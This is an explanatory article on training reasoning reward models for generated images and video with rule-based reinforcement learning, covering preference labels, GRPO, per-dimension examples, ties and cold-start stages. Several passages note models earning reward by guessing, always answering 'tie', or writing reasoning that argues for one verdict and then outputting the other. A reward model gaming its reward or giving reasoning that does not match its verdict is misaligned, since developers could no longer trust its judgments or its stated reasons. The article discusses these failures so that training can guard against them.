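# Training image and video reward models that reason before they judge, with rule-based reinforcement learning

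## What a reasoning reward model for images and video is

A multimodal reward model predicts which of two images, videos or answers about an image people would prefer. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and training an image generator can require far more of them than annotators could supply. Developers therefore train the reward model on a limited set of human choices, then use its predictions in place of new human judgments.

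The reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, with a human label for which is better or whether they tie. Suppose the prompt asks for a red bicycle leaning against a blue door. Image A has both colours right, but its front wheel is bent. Image B has a perfect wheel, but its door is green. An annotator picks A, but may also judge aspects of the images separately, for instance that A follows the prompt better and B has better visual quality. Each such aspect is a dimension, and the choice for the pair as a whole is the overall judgment.

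*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of these predictions for models that answer questions about images, and the same uses apply to generators. In reinforcement learning, the reward model rates the images a generator produces, and each update makes highly rated images more likely. The reward model can also remove noisy examples from a dataset, or choose the best of several samples, such as eight images generated for one prompt, to show the user. It can also replace human raters when developers evaluate a finished system. Training is the most demanding use, because a misjudgment that would affect only one choice among eight images can, over thousands of updates, affect everything the generator makes.

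### From a score to written reasoning

The older design outputs a number. Developers take a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video frames), remove the layer that produces words and put a small scoring layer in its place. The result is a discriminative reward model. For a prompt x and an output y it returns a score r(x, y), and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

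P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other))

Say the model scores the bicycle images at 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The gap of 0.8 translates to a 69% chance that A is the preferred image. The annotator picked A, so the loss is 0.37. Had the annotator picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the update would have pushed the two scores much harder in the opposite direction. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

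*ImageReward* and *PickScore*, two models from 2023 for judging generated images, produce scores of this kind. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classes both as discriminative. Such models are fast because they produce the score in one pass through the network, but their output doesn't explain it. If the score for image A is too low, users can't tell from the output whether the model missed the bent wheel or misread the colour of the door.

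A generative reward model keeps the word-producing layer and answers in text. It receives the prompt, both outputs and an instruction to say which is better, then produces a single token, "A" or "B". *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes training as raising the probability of the token that matches the human label, which is ordinary next-word training with a very short target. A single letter explains no more than a score does, but because the model can still write, developers can have it write something before the verdict.

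The reasoning variant's response has two marked-off parts, a reasoning trace and then the final judgment. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced one such model, UnifiedReward-Think, in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. It reasons step by step through several dimensions. For the bicycle pair, a trace in that style might compare how well each image follows the prompt, then their visual quality, before the model chooses A. Someone who disagrees with the judgment can see which dimension decided it.

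Writing out its reasoning may make a reward model's verdict better as well as easier to inspect. The case for this is easiest to see in text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a word problem in which someone cancels a $60 cable package for three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution leaves out the word "each", so it prices the pair at $8 and gives a saving of $42 instead of $34. A discriminative model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning model calculated the price of the pair as $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but the mechanism is plausible, because a model that writes out the intermediate step has a chance to compare it with the same step in the proposed solution.

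A second advantage of a reasoning model is that it can produce a different trace each time it runs, and a majority vote over several traces can cancel some of the errors. A discriminative model returns the same score on every run (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*), so running it again doesn't help.

A reasoning reward model takes more computation than a scoring layer because it generates a whole trace, while the scoring layer outputs one number. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the competing designs on the same data and found that the reasoning model did better on one benchmark and the plain scoring model did better on another. They then built their own system around the scoring layer, partly because it takes less computation to run inside a reinforcement learning loop.

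### The human label as an answer key

A reasoning model needs reasoning to learn from, but preference datasets mostly record which option the annotator chose, not why. Paying people to write explanations is hard to scale. *BaseReward* also tested a design in which the model writes a critique and a scoring layer then rates the critique. Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, and they attributed the original version's somewhat better results to its use of handwritten ones.

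Reinforcement learning gets around this gap because no one has to specify what good reasoning about a bent wheel looks like. The model writes its own trace and ends with a verdict, which a short program compares with the human label. A reward from a fixed check like this is called a rule-based reward. *MSRL* starts from the simplest version, in which a response earns 1 point for having the required structure (the format reward) and 1 point for a verdict that matches the label (the accuracy reward). Suppose the model writes eight well-formed responses about the bicycle images, and five end in "A", which matches the label. Those five earn 2 points each, and the other three earn 1. The usual algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

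The idea comes from mathematics, where it had worked for DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose developers rewarded it for reaching correct final answers. But a preference label is a weaker check than the solution to an equation. A model will rarely solve an equation by luck, whereas with two options and no ties, a random guess earns the accuracy reward half the time. *Generative Verifiers* reports this problem with yes-or-no answers, where many traces that ended in the right answer were still poor. The reward also doesn't depend on the reasoning in the trace. *R1-Reward* reports that during training the model often argued for one answer and then output the other. The label is also an annotator's opinion, and another annotator might care more about the wheel than about the door, in which case the rule would reward the opposite verdict.

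People don't have to annotate reasoning, but training still requires human preference labels, which are scarce for images and video. Because of this scarcity, Wang and colleagues, in *MSRL*, run reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only preference examples before training the model on any labelled images. Many projects also get their first reasoning traces from a stronger model. *R1-Reward* got weak results from reinforcement learning alone, so it first used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write reasoning for 200,000 preference pairs.

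### Where the approach came from

This line of work began with text. *Generative Verifiers*, from August 2024, treated reward modelling as next-word prediction, mainly to check solutions to mathematics problems. Two months later, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to human preferences between chatbot answers in *Generative Reward Models*. Their model wrote a reasoning trace and a verdict for each pair of answers, and they used the human label to separate the traces that led to the right verdict from those that didn't.

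Fine-tuning on only the successful traces gave 67.4% agreement with the labels on held-out data, about the same as prompting the untrained model to reason (67.75%). Training the model to make successful traces more likely relative to failed ones gave 73.9%. This was about as accurate as a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data, and considerably more accurate on a benchmark unlike the training data. GRPO also learns from the difference between successful and failed responses, so this result is an early hint of why reinforcement learning might suit the problem better than imitation.

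By the spring of 2025, several groups had taken that step at about the same time. In March, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Insight*, used GRPO to train a vision-language model to rate the quality of a single image, with a reward of 1 whenever its rating was close enough to the average human rating. Two text models followed in April. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained one that writes its own criteria and then scores any number of answers against them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained a judge for pairs of answers. They had noticed that supervised fine-tuning helped such judges least in the subject areas where the most questions require reasoning, although this trend is based on only five areas.

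*R1-Reward* and UnifiedReward-Think followed in May 2025 and applied the method to multimodal preference pairs. UnifiedReward-Think uses GRPO, while *R1-Reward* uses a version of a related method, Reinforce++, that was modified because the original proved unstable. *R1-Reward* describes itself as the first known attempt to bring reinforcement learning into reward modelling, but the April papers had already done this for text. UnifiedReward-Think makes the narrower claim of being the first reward model to reason at length about both generated images and answers to questions about images, and none of the earlier work described here contradicts it. The range of inputs has kept growing since. *VA-Judger* (2026) covers videos generated together with their sound, and its judgments include whether picture and audio fit each other.

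### Two different tasks

The phrase "multimodal reward model" covers two kinds of task. In a generation task, the prompt is text and the model compares two images or two videos made from it, as in the bicycle example. In an understanding task, the image or video is part of the question and the model compares two written answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a kayaker and a question about what the kayaker is wearing. If one answer says yellow and the other says red, the photograph shows which is right.

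No such fact settles the bicycle pair. The model can check the colour of the door, but whether a wrong colour is worse than a bent wheel depends on what people care about. A trace that weighs the dimensions differently from the annotators will end in the wrong verdict even if every observation in it is correct. Video adds motion, which the model must infer from a limited number of frames.

*R1-Reward* handles only understanding tasks, while UnifiedReward-Think and *MSRL* handle both understanding and generation. A result for one kind of task may not hold for the other. For example, the side-by-side comparison in *BaseReward* used only written answers, so the designs might rank differently on generated images.

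### The order of the work

To build one of these models, developers first turn annotators' judgments, which often include one for each dimension and one overall per pair, into training examples with answers that a program can check. They then train the model in a short supervised stage, called the cold start, to write a trace and then a verdict in the required format. Finally, they write reward rules that define a correct response and how much reward each part of it receives, and run GRPO with them.

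A rising reward does not guarantee sound reasoning, so the developers next check whether the traces support the verdicts. They then measure the model's agreement with human labels on pairs it has not seen, and finally use the model to train a generator.

Some projects change this order. For UnifiedReward-Think, Wang and colleagues added a stage between the cold start and GRPO. They ran the model on a large mixed set of preference pairs, fine-tuned it on the responses with correct verdicts (rejection sampling), and saved the pairs it got wrong for GRPO.

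## Turning multi-dimensional annotations into training examples

A rule-based reward needs a question with one correct answer, but annotations rarely come in that form. For a single pair of videos, annotators may fill in nine fields or 72, some of them comparisons and others ratings. Developers have to decide which fields to turn into questions and whether the model should answer them separately or in one response.

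### What annotators record

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gave 16,000 prompts to 12 video generators and arranged the resulting 108,000 videos into 182,000 pairs. Later work calls this dataset VideoGen-Reward. For each pair, annotators chose "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" on each of three dimensions. Text alignment covers whether the subjects, actions, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt. Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, such as sharpness, detail, composition and bodies without deformities. Motion quality covers what appears only over time, including stability from frame to frame, movement that obeys physics, and enough movement that the scene isn't still.

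The annotators also rated every video from 1 to 5 on the same dimensions, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two kinds of annotation as training data. A model trained on the comparisons predicted held-out preferences more accurately than one trained on the ratings, and the advantage persisted as they added data. Their explanation is that annotators can often tell which of two videos is better even when they would give both the same rating. Converting ratings into comparisons would therefore label two videos rated 4 as tied, even if the annotator would have preferred one of them.

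Three people judged each pair, and another reviewer settled any disagreement. The final labels therefore don't show which pairs the annotators disagreed on.

MJ-Bench-Video is much smaller and more detailed. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-VIDEO*, collected 5,421 pairs of videos and had annotators judge them in five categories: alignment, safety, fineness (roughly, visual detail and polish), coherence and consistency, and bias and fairness. The categories are divided into 28 finer criteria. Annotators rate each video separately as good, average or bad on every category and criterion, which makes 66 ratings per pair. They compare the two videos only six times, once for each category and once overall. A pair can thus supply six examples with a human comparison as the answer. The 28 criteria can supply more only if the developer derives comparisons from the three-step ratings, which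 would produce many false ties.

Some projects have annotators judge each image or video on its own instead of asking for comparisons on each dimension. For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had annotators answer yes-or-no questions, 61 for images and 64 for videos. The researchers wrote these questions by splitting graded scales (18 for images, 20 for videos) into binary steps. Annotators agreed on about 89% of the answers, and the dataset holds about 5 million answers. For *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected simpler labels of this kind for generated robot videos, marking defects in the robot, in the objects and in the interaction between them.

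*VA-Judger*, the reward model for videos with sound, uses a scheme that takes annotators less effort. They choose the better clip and then mark only the dimensions that justify the choice, so the dataset never records a dimension on which the losing clip was better.

### Splitting one pair into several examples

A pair with labels on d dimensions can become up to d single-dimension examples, plus one for the overall judgment if the annotators gave one. The procedure is short:

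1. List the labels that the annotators actually gave for the pair. A dimension without a label produces no example.
2. For each label, write a prompt that presents both videos, names one dimension, defines it as the annotators' guidelines did, and lists the permitted answers.
3. Store the label as the only correct answer.
4. If there is an overall label, add an example that asks which video is better with everything taken into account.

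Suppose two generators receive the prompt "a brown dog catches a red frisbee on a beach". In video 1 the dog catches the frisbee, but its legs slide over the sand as if on ice. In video 2 the dog runs convincingly and no frisbee ever appears. The frames are equally sharp. An annotator records text alignment = video 1, visual quality = tie, motion quality = video 2 and overall = video 1. The split gives four examples, each accompanied by the same two videos:

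| Dimension | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text alignment | Which video better matches the subjects, actions, setting, style and camera movement in the prompt? | Video 1 |
| Visual quality | Going by still frames only, which video is clearer, more detailed and more plausible? | Tie |
| Motion quality | Which video has steadier and more natural movement, whether or not it matches the prompt? | Video 2 |
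| Overall | Taking everything into account, which video is better? | Video 1 |

A joint example requires all four judgments in one response. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this format for a video reward model that can retrieve extra frames while it reasons. For the dog videos, the correct ending would be "TA=1, VQ=0, MQ=2, OA=1", where 0 stands for a tie and OA for the overall judgment.

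### Why the overall label misleads about motion

Suppose the developer keeps only the overall label, and the model writes eight responses about the dog. Five choose video 1 and earn the accuracy reward. Three of those five wrongly rate video 1's movement as better, while the other two correctly rate video 2's movement as better but give more weight to the missing frisbee. The remaining three responses also rate video 2's movement as better, choose video 2 for that reason, and earn no reward.

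All three responses with the false claim about motion earn the reward, compared with two of the five that got the motion right. The GRPO update will therefore make the false claim more likely, even though nobody labelled video 1 as better for motion. With the motion example from the table, only the answer "video 2" earns any reward.

How much damage this does depends on how often the preferred output is worse on some dimension. Xu and colleagues examined 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, and found biases on several of their 18 finer dimensions. They also found biases in the images from a generator trained on Pick-a-Pic preferences. They measured both with their own reward model, so some of the pattern could be its errors. To address the biases, they trained generators only on pairs in which the winner is at least as good on every dimension.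 That filter would discard the dog pair, whereas the split keeps it and uses the disagreement.

The dimension labels can't replace the overall label either, because they don't record how people weigh one dimension against another. If a win for video 1 counts as +1 and a win for video 2 as −1, the three dimension labels for the dog videos average to zero, which is a tie, but the annotator preferred video 1. Xu and colleagues first train their model to answer the yes-or-no questions, then fit one weight per question so that the weighted sum of "yes" answers predicts which output people prefer. For videos, they needed only 1,795 labelled pairs to fit these weights.

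There is also some evidence that dimension labels improve the overall judgment. Tong and colleagues compared their full model, which scores the criteria, combines them by category and then weights the categories, with a version that predicts an overall score directly from the video. The full model did better by 5.45% on average across three test sets. Both versions output scores without writing any reasoning. The simpler version also lacks both the dimension labels and the layers trained on them, so the improvement could come from the labels, the architecture or both.

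### Precedents for asking about one dimension

Several projects already train on one dimension at a time. The clearest large-scale case is *VisionReward*, which turns each yes-or-no question into a separate training example. Its training is supervised, and the model answers without reasoning first.

*GRADEO* (Mou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning to the training examples. Each prompt contains the instructions and criteria for one of seven dimensions, ranging from visual quality to safety and creativity. The model plans its assessment, describes the video, analyses it and gives a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o rewrote human rationales into this four-part form, and the model learned from them through supervised fine-tuning only. The original annotations may already have covered one dimension each, leaving nothing to split. There are 16,000 annotations for 3,300 videos, or about five per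 video, which is what one would expect if five annotators scored each video on a single dimension.

The closest precedent in reinforcement learning is *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which builds each query from one target dimension and the video's text prompt, and trains with GRPO on only 30 preference pairs per dimension. The model first writes its own criteria for the query, then scores each video separately. The reward grows with the margin by which the preferred video outscores the other. By contrast, in the split shown in the table, the model is given both videos at once and has to name the winner or declare a tie.

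*ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the choice of pairs. GPT-4o first scored robot videos on physical realism, plausibility of the robot's motion, task completion and visual quality. A search program then looked for pairs that differ a lot on one dimension and hardly at all on the other three, and tagged each pair with that dimension. The resulting dataset has about 235,000 preferences. The reward model has a separate scoring head for each dimension, trained mainly on the pairs tagged with that dimension. It produces scores without written reasoning. The dataset shows how to isolate a dimension, but it provides little evidence about human preferences because its labels come from GPT-4o.

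None of these four projects combines a human label for a pair, a question about one dimension, three possible answers and a GRPO reward for the right one, as the dog example does. Each part has worked somewhere, so the combination is plausible, but that doesn't establish how well it performs.

### Separate questions or one joint response

In a single-dimension example, the model judges one quality, such as motion, and the program checks only that judgment. A joint response that gets motion right and text alignment wrong receives one total reward, and GRPO applies that total to the whole response, including the sentences about motion. However, a single answer with three options is easier to guess than a joint one.

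Splitting also multiplies the number of examples. The 182,000 pairs in VideoGen-Reward have three dimension labels each and would become 546,000 examples. The 4,336 training pairs in MJ-Bench-Video would become 26,016 if a developer used all five categories and the overall judgment. These totals overstate the gain because the added examples reuse the same videos.

Separate questions also take more compute. In VR-Thinker, a video frame takes up roughly 500 tokens, and a query starts with four frames from each of two videos, or about 4,000 tokens in total. A typical passage of reasoning has fewer than 400. Four separate questions about a pair therefore use about 16,000 tokens of video, compared with 4,000 for a joint example, and the shorter reasoning traces save little. With eight sampled responses per question, the model also has to generate 32 responses instead of eight. A developer with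 too little compute for this could ask one randomly chosen question each time a pair comes up. This would use as many video tokens as joint examples do, and the model would still train on every dimension over several passes through the data.

Separate questions make it easier to use datasets with missing labels. Wang and colleagues wanted a label for every part of the joint response in VR-Thinker, so they left out VideoDPO and LiFT-HRA, which have only overall preferences. With separate questions, those datasets could still have supplied examples of overall preferences. VideoGen-Reward's annotators, by contrast, compared the training pairs on three dimensions but gave no overall preference. Only the associated test set, VideoGen-RewardBench, has one. VR-Thinker's training nevertheless uses an overall label for the VideoGen-Reward pairs, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained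 it. If they averaged the dimensions, pairs like the dog videos would have received the wrong label.

Joint examples can have missing dimension labels if the reward skips them. The *VA-Judger* model scores both clips on five dimensions in every response, but the dimension part of its reward covers only the dimensions that the annotator marked. Treating an unmarked dimension as a tie would be a mistake, because the annotator may well have had a preference and seen no reason to mention it. Splitting these labels into one example per dimension would create a less obvious problem, because every marked dimension favours the winner by design. An annotator following these instructions would choose the first dog video, mark prompt alignment and leave motion blank. A model could therefore answer all the resulting questions correctly by naming whichever clip it rates higher overall.

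A weaker form of this problem affects any dataset in which the dimensions are correlated. Sharp videos tend to come from generators that also produce good movement, and an annotator who likes a video may rate it higher on every dimension. Suppose the motion label and the overall label agree on 85% of pairs. A model that ignores the word "motion" and always reports its overall preference will be right on 85% of the motion questions. It can learn to tell motion from overall quality only from the other 15%, so it makes sense to show it pairs like the dog videos more often, or to select pairs by *ReWorld*'s method with human labels in place of GPT-4o's.

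Verdicts in a joint response can also become correlated because the model writes them in order and can see the earlier ones while it writes the later ones. After "TA=1, VQ=1", another 1 is an easy continuation. The two sample answers in VR-Thinker's prompt may strengthen this tendency. Both contain wins for video 1 and ties, and neither includes a dimension that goes against the overall judgment. A developer who prefers joint examples could at least add a sample answer that does.

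Separate questions remove that route, but the text prompt can still influence judgments that shouldn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues point out that when a scoring model reads both the video and the prompt before scoring, the same video can get different visual-quality scores with different prompts. They made their model produce the visual and motion scores from a position before the prompt, so the text couldn't affect them. On VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties, this raised motion accuracy from 72.4% to 74.7% but lowered visual-quality accuracy from 76.3% to 75.7%. The equivalent in a split dataset would be to leave the text prompt out of the visual and motion questions. Given the mixed results, this is worth testing before adopting.

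These arguments are inferred from how the formats work, since none of these projects trains one model on split examples and another on joint examples from the same labels. VR-Thinker's experiments vary the weight of the dimension judgments within a joint response, and *RewardVerse* uses single-dimension questions throughout. Without a direct comparison, split examples seem better when labels are incomplete or come from several datasets, and joint examples seem better when every pair has every label and video processing is the main use of compute.

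### Combining datasets that name their dimensions differently

VR-Thinker learns from three datasets, the third being a set of 2,600 text-to-video comparisons by the annotation company Rapidata. Wang and colleagues mapped their dimensions onto three common ones:

| Common dimension | VideoGen-Reward | MJ-Bench-Video | Rapidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | Text alignment | Alignment | Alignment |
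| Visual quality | Visual quality | Fineness | Preference |
| Motion and coherence | Motion quality | Coherence and consistency | Coherence |

According to Rapidata, its "preference" label reflects visual appeal, so it is in the middle row even though the name suggests an overall judgment. VR-Thinker drops the two remaining MJ-Bench-Video categories, safety and bias, which have no counterpart in the other datasets. The prompt keeps each dataset's own names for the dimensions and explains each in one line.

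One line may not be enough, because the definitions differ in ways that can reverse a label. Annotators for VideoGen-Reward are told to mark down a video with hardly any movement. In MJ-Bench-Video, coherence and consistency covers stable objects and continuous action, so a nearly frozen video could score very well. Disturbing content counts against visual quality in VideoGen-Reward but falls under a separate safety category in MJ-Bench-Video. If the prompt leaves out these rules, the model will see similar pairs with opposite labels and nothing in the input to explain the difference.

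When Wang and colleagues retrained the model without any MJ-Bench-Video examples, accuracy on that dataset's test pairs, excluding ties, fell only from 75.6% to 75.1%, and results on the other two benchmarks barely changed. The mapping evidently did no harm, but MJ-Bench-Video made up about 4% of the training data, so the experiment couldn't have shown much harm or benefit.

Single-dimension examples make most of this mapping unnecessary. Each question can use the dimension name and full definition from its own dataset, and the safety and bias questions can stay. A common set of names is still useful for reporting accuracy by dimension or combining the judgments later.

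### Ties and balanced labels

Ties are common enough that a developer has to decide what to do with them. VideoGen-RewardBench's accuracy measure with ties uses the tie threshold that gives each scoring model its highest accuracy. A model with random scores does best on motion by calling every pair a tie, which is right 59% of the time, so about 59% of the motion labels must be ties. The share for visual quality is about 47%. The published figures for the overall judgment are consistent with a much lower share, roughly one pair in six, which suggests that people who can't separate two videos on motion usually still prefer one of them.

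Dropping the ties would simplify the task to a two-way choice, but it would discard more than half of such motion labels, and the model would never learn to recognise two videos that move equally well. Liu and colleagues trained two otherwise identical scoring models, one with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and one with a version that includes ties. Learning from ties raised accuracy with ties included from 52.3% to 60.5% on visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% on motion, but by only half a point on text alignment. Accuracy with ties excluded changed by about one point at most. This supports keeping "tie" as a third answer, although the evidence comes from scoring models, which represent a tie as a small gap between two numbers, while a reasoning model has to output the word.

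The frequency of ties also depends on how the researchers selected the pairs. Tong and colleagues started with 42,809 pairs and had three AI models score both videos on all five categories. They discarded any pair with identical scores throughout, and human reviewers then removed pairs that looked too similar. These steps removed many likely ties before annotation. A model trained on a mixture of datasets therefore learns a compromise about when to call a tie, and may call too many or too few on any one dataset.

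If ties make up 59% of the motion examples, a model can earn a lot of reward by always answering "tie". Developers usually guard against this by balancing the answers separately for each dimension. For example, from 1,000 motion examples with 590 ties and 205 wins for each position, a developer could keep all the wins and 205 of the ties, and train on 615 examples. In *VisionReward*, Xu and colleagues balance the "yes" and "no" answers for each question, which leaves out most of the possible questions. After sampling, their image training set has 97,680 questions for 40,743 images, or about 2.4 per image out of a possible 61.

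Joint examples are harder to balance because removing a pair removes all its labels. Removing the dog videos to reduce visual-quality ties would also remove a useful motion label. With separate examples, the developer can delete the visual-quality question and keep the other three. In either case, the test set should stay unbalanced, because a model trained on one-third ties may predict ties too rarely when their true share is 59%, and a balanced test set would hide this error.

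### Order of the videos and the train-test split

A model that compares two videos may learn to favour the one it sees first. Showing each pair in both orders gives each position the same number of wins, which removes any reward for this bias. When the videos are swapped, every "video 1" label becomes "video 2" and vice versa, while ties stay the same. The joint answer for the dog videos would change from "TA=1, VQ=0, MQ=2, OA=1" to "TA=2, VQ=0, MQ=1, OA=2". Any reasoning trace written for the original order needs the same correction, so it is often easier to generate a new one. Tang and colleagues avoid position bias by scoring each video alone, but their model never compares the two directly.

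Counting each pair in both orders can make a dataset look larger than it is. Wang and colleagues list 8,700 training items from MJ-Bench-Video, almost exactly twice the 4,336 training pairs that Tong and colleagues report. Wang and colleagues may have counted each pair twice in this way, or counted videos instead of pairs, and anyone trying to reproduce the training set would need to know which.

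Developers must divide the data into training and test sets before they split the pairs by dimension and swap the video order, and they should divide it by prompt. VideoGen-Reward has about 11 pairs per prompt, and each video appears in three or four pairs. With three dimensions and both orders, each prompt yields nearly 70 examples. If a developer shuffled all the examples and set aside a tenth for testing, the model would have seen almost all the test videos in training, sometimes in the same pair with a different question, so accuracy would partly measure memorization. Liu and colleagues avoid this by validating on 13,000 pairs whose prompts never occur in the training data.

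In MJ-Bench-Video, every pair has its own prompt, so dividing the pairs at random also keeps training and test prompts separate, provided this happens before the pairs are split by dimension. Merging datasets can make the prompts overlap again. MJ-Bench-Video and *VisionReward* both draw prompts from VidProM, a public collection of prompts that people wrote for video generators, so a prompt in the training part of one may also be in the test part of the other. The safe order is to merge the datasets, group everything that shares a prompt, and then assign whole groups to training or testing.

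## Teaching the reasoning format and choosing examples for reinforcement learning

Most projects don't start GRPO as soon as every training example has one correct answer, because the model learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same input, and an untrained model may give eight responses that all earn nothing. If only one response in 20 has the required structure, the other 19 earn neither the format reward nor the accuracy reward, because a program can't find the verdict in them. In 66% of groups of eight, every response then scores zero, so none is better than the group's average and the model learns nothing from that input.

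The usual remedy is to begin with a cold start:

1. Choose a small set of preference pairs.
2. Have a stronger model, the teacher, write reasoning and a verdict for each pair in the required format.
3. Discard the traces whose verdict differs from the label.
4. Fine-tune the reward model to reproduce the remaining traces.

The loss is the one for ordinary next-word training, where x is the input and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the trace:

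loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This stage weights every token equally in the training loss. A verdict such as "Image 1 is better" is only a few tokens after several hundred tokens of reasoning, so the model mostly learns the format of a reasoning trace and only a little about which image to choose.

### Three sources of first traces

For the cold start of UnifiedReward-Think, Wang and colleagues used 5,000 GPT-4o traces comparing pairs of generated images. The model learns to score each image out of ten on several dimensions, add up the scores and choose the image with the higher total. In one example, two images of a boy eating ramen get 26 and 22 points. None of the traces cover videos or answers to questions. Wang and colleagues argue that a video can be treated as a series of images, so a model that has learned the format on images can use it on other tasks. Their starting model,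 UnifiedReward, could already do all these judging tasks without reasoning, and an image-only cold start might not work for a model that had never judged a video.

VR-Thinker's format is harder to learn because the model has to summarise the frames it has seen, give a provisional answer with a confidence level, and request further frames in an exact syntax. Wang and colleagues used only 1,200 traces from GPT-4o, but filtered them more strictly. They kept a trace only if every segment followed the format and all four judgments (three dimensions and overall) matched the labels. With three possible answers per judgment, a random guess matches the overall label one time in three, but matches all four labels only one time in 81. Real guesses are correlated across judgments, so more than one in 81 get through.

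If the teacher gets each of the four judgments right 70% of the time, independently, the strict filter keeps only 24% of its traces. Those traces probably also come disproportionately from pairs in which one video is better on every dimension, because a teacher can pass those by forming one impression and repeating it four times. That shortcut would fail on the frisbee videos, where the dog moves better in the video that loses overall. A developer could check for this bias by comparing how often the dimensions disagree before and after filtering.

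*R1-Reward* has by far the largest cold start of the three, with 200,000 pairs. About half of them come from MM-RLHF, which has human labels. The rest come from other collections, including RLAIF-V, which is built from AI feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to three attempts at each pair and recorded how many it needed to match the label. They later used this number to choose which pairs go into reinforcement learning.

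### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct traces

Wang and colleagues had about 100,000 pairs left for UnifiedReward-Think's rejection sampling stage, covering generated images, generated videos, and answers to questions about both. They used GRPO only on pairs the model had judged incorrectly, because GRPO takes far more compute per pair, sampling eight responses each time, and adds little on pairs the model can already judge correctly.

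Poor traces can reach the correct verdict by luck, so selecting traces by their verdict puts some poor ones into the fine-tuning set. At this stage, VR-Thinker applies the same all-judgments filter as in its cold start, which removes more of these lucky traces. Wang and colleagues sample several traces for each pair to get enough that pass.

They also varied the amount of data in this stage and measured accuracy after GRPO. More examples helped at first, but 40,000 did worse than a smaller number. They suggest that long supervised training makes the model's responses too uniform. If a model gives the same verdict 70% of the time, about 6% of its groups of eight responses will be unanimous. At 97%, the share rises to about 78%, and GRPO can learn little from a unanimous group. This explanation fits the result, but they don't report measuring how varied the responses were, so the 40,000 examples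 might have hurt accuracy in another way, such as by including more poor traces. The best amount will also depend on the model and the filter, so it is best chosen by accuracy after GRPO, since accuracy directly after fine-tuning could favor a larger set than is useful.

### What each stage adds

Wang and colleagues tested UnifiedReward-Think after every stage. The figures are percentages of agreement with the labels, excluding ties for the three generation benchmarks:

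| Stage | Answers about images (VLRewardBench) | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reasoning | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| After cold start | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |

The cold start made the model worse on all four tasks. Its score on generated images fell by 2.3 points, about as much as on videos, even though the traces covered only generated images. The model had been trained to give short answers, so the unfamiliar reasoning format is a likelier cause than the traces' narrow coverage.

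Rejection sampling added more than GRPO on every benchmark in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that GRPO brought the largest gains. The difference was 3.6 points to 3.4 on GenAI-Bench videos and 3.4 to 0.5 on images. However, part of the gain from rejection sampling only made up for a drop during the cold start. On GenAI-Bench videos, the two supervised stages, cold start and rejection sampling, together gained 1.7 points over the starting model, and GRPO then gained twice that. On images and on VLRewardBench, most of the improvement came before GRPO. Some of these differences are also small for the size of the test. VLRewardBench has 1,250 examples, so a result near 73% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

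Reinforcement learning produced a larger gain in *R1-Reward*. Zhang and colleagues report that the model's VLRewardBench score rose from 64.8% after the cold start to 71.9% after reinforcement learning. In both projects, scores improved most on hallucination, the category in which an answer may describe something that isn't in the image. The hallucination score rose from 72.3% to 85.7% in *R1-Reward*, and from 64.9% to 72.7% during UnifiedReward-Think's GRPO stage. These answers can be checked against the image, so their labels should be fairly reliable.

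The dip after a cold start also occurs outside reward modelling. *ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, reports that supervised warm-up improved response format but left accuracy below the starting model's until GRPO raised it. A drop at this point is therefore not a reason to abandon a run.

None of these before-and-after figures shows whether the cold start was necessary, because that requires a run without one. Wang and colleagues came closer with VR-Thinker by removing stages and comparing the models after GRPO. Both supervised stages improved the final result, and rejection sampling helped more than the cold start. One would expect supervised training to help with a format that includes tool calls, since a model is unlikely to produce that format by chance.

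### How much the teacher matters

GPT-4o wrote the first reasoning traces in all three projects, so the finished reward models might still judge the way it does. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced it with two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and kept the rest of VR-Thinker's training the same. The choice of teacher made a small difference after the cold start, less after rejection sampling, and almost none after GRPO. They conclude that GPT-4o supplied the format but not the ability to judge.

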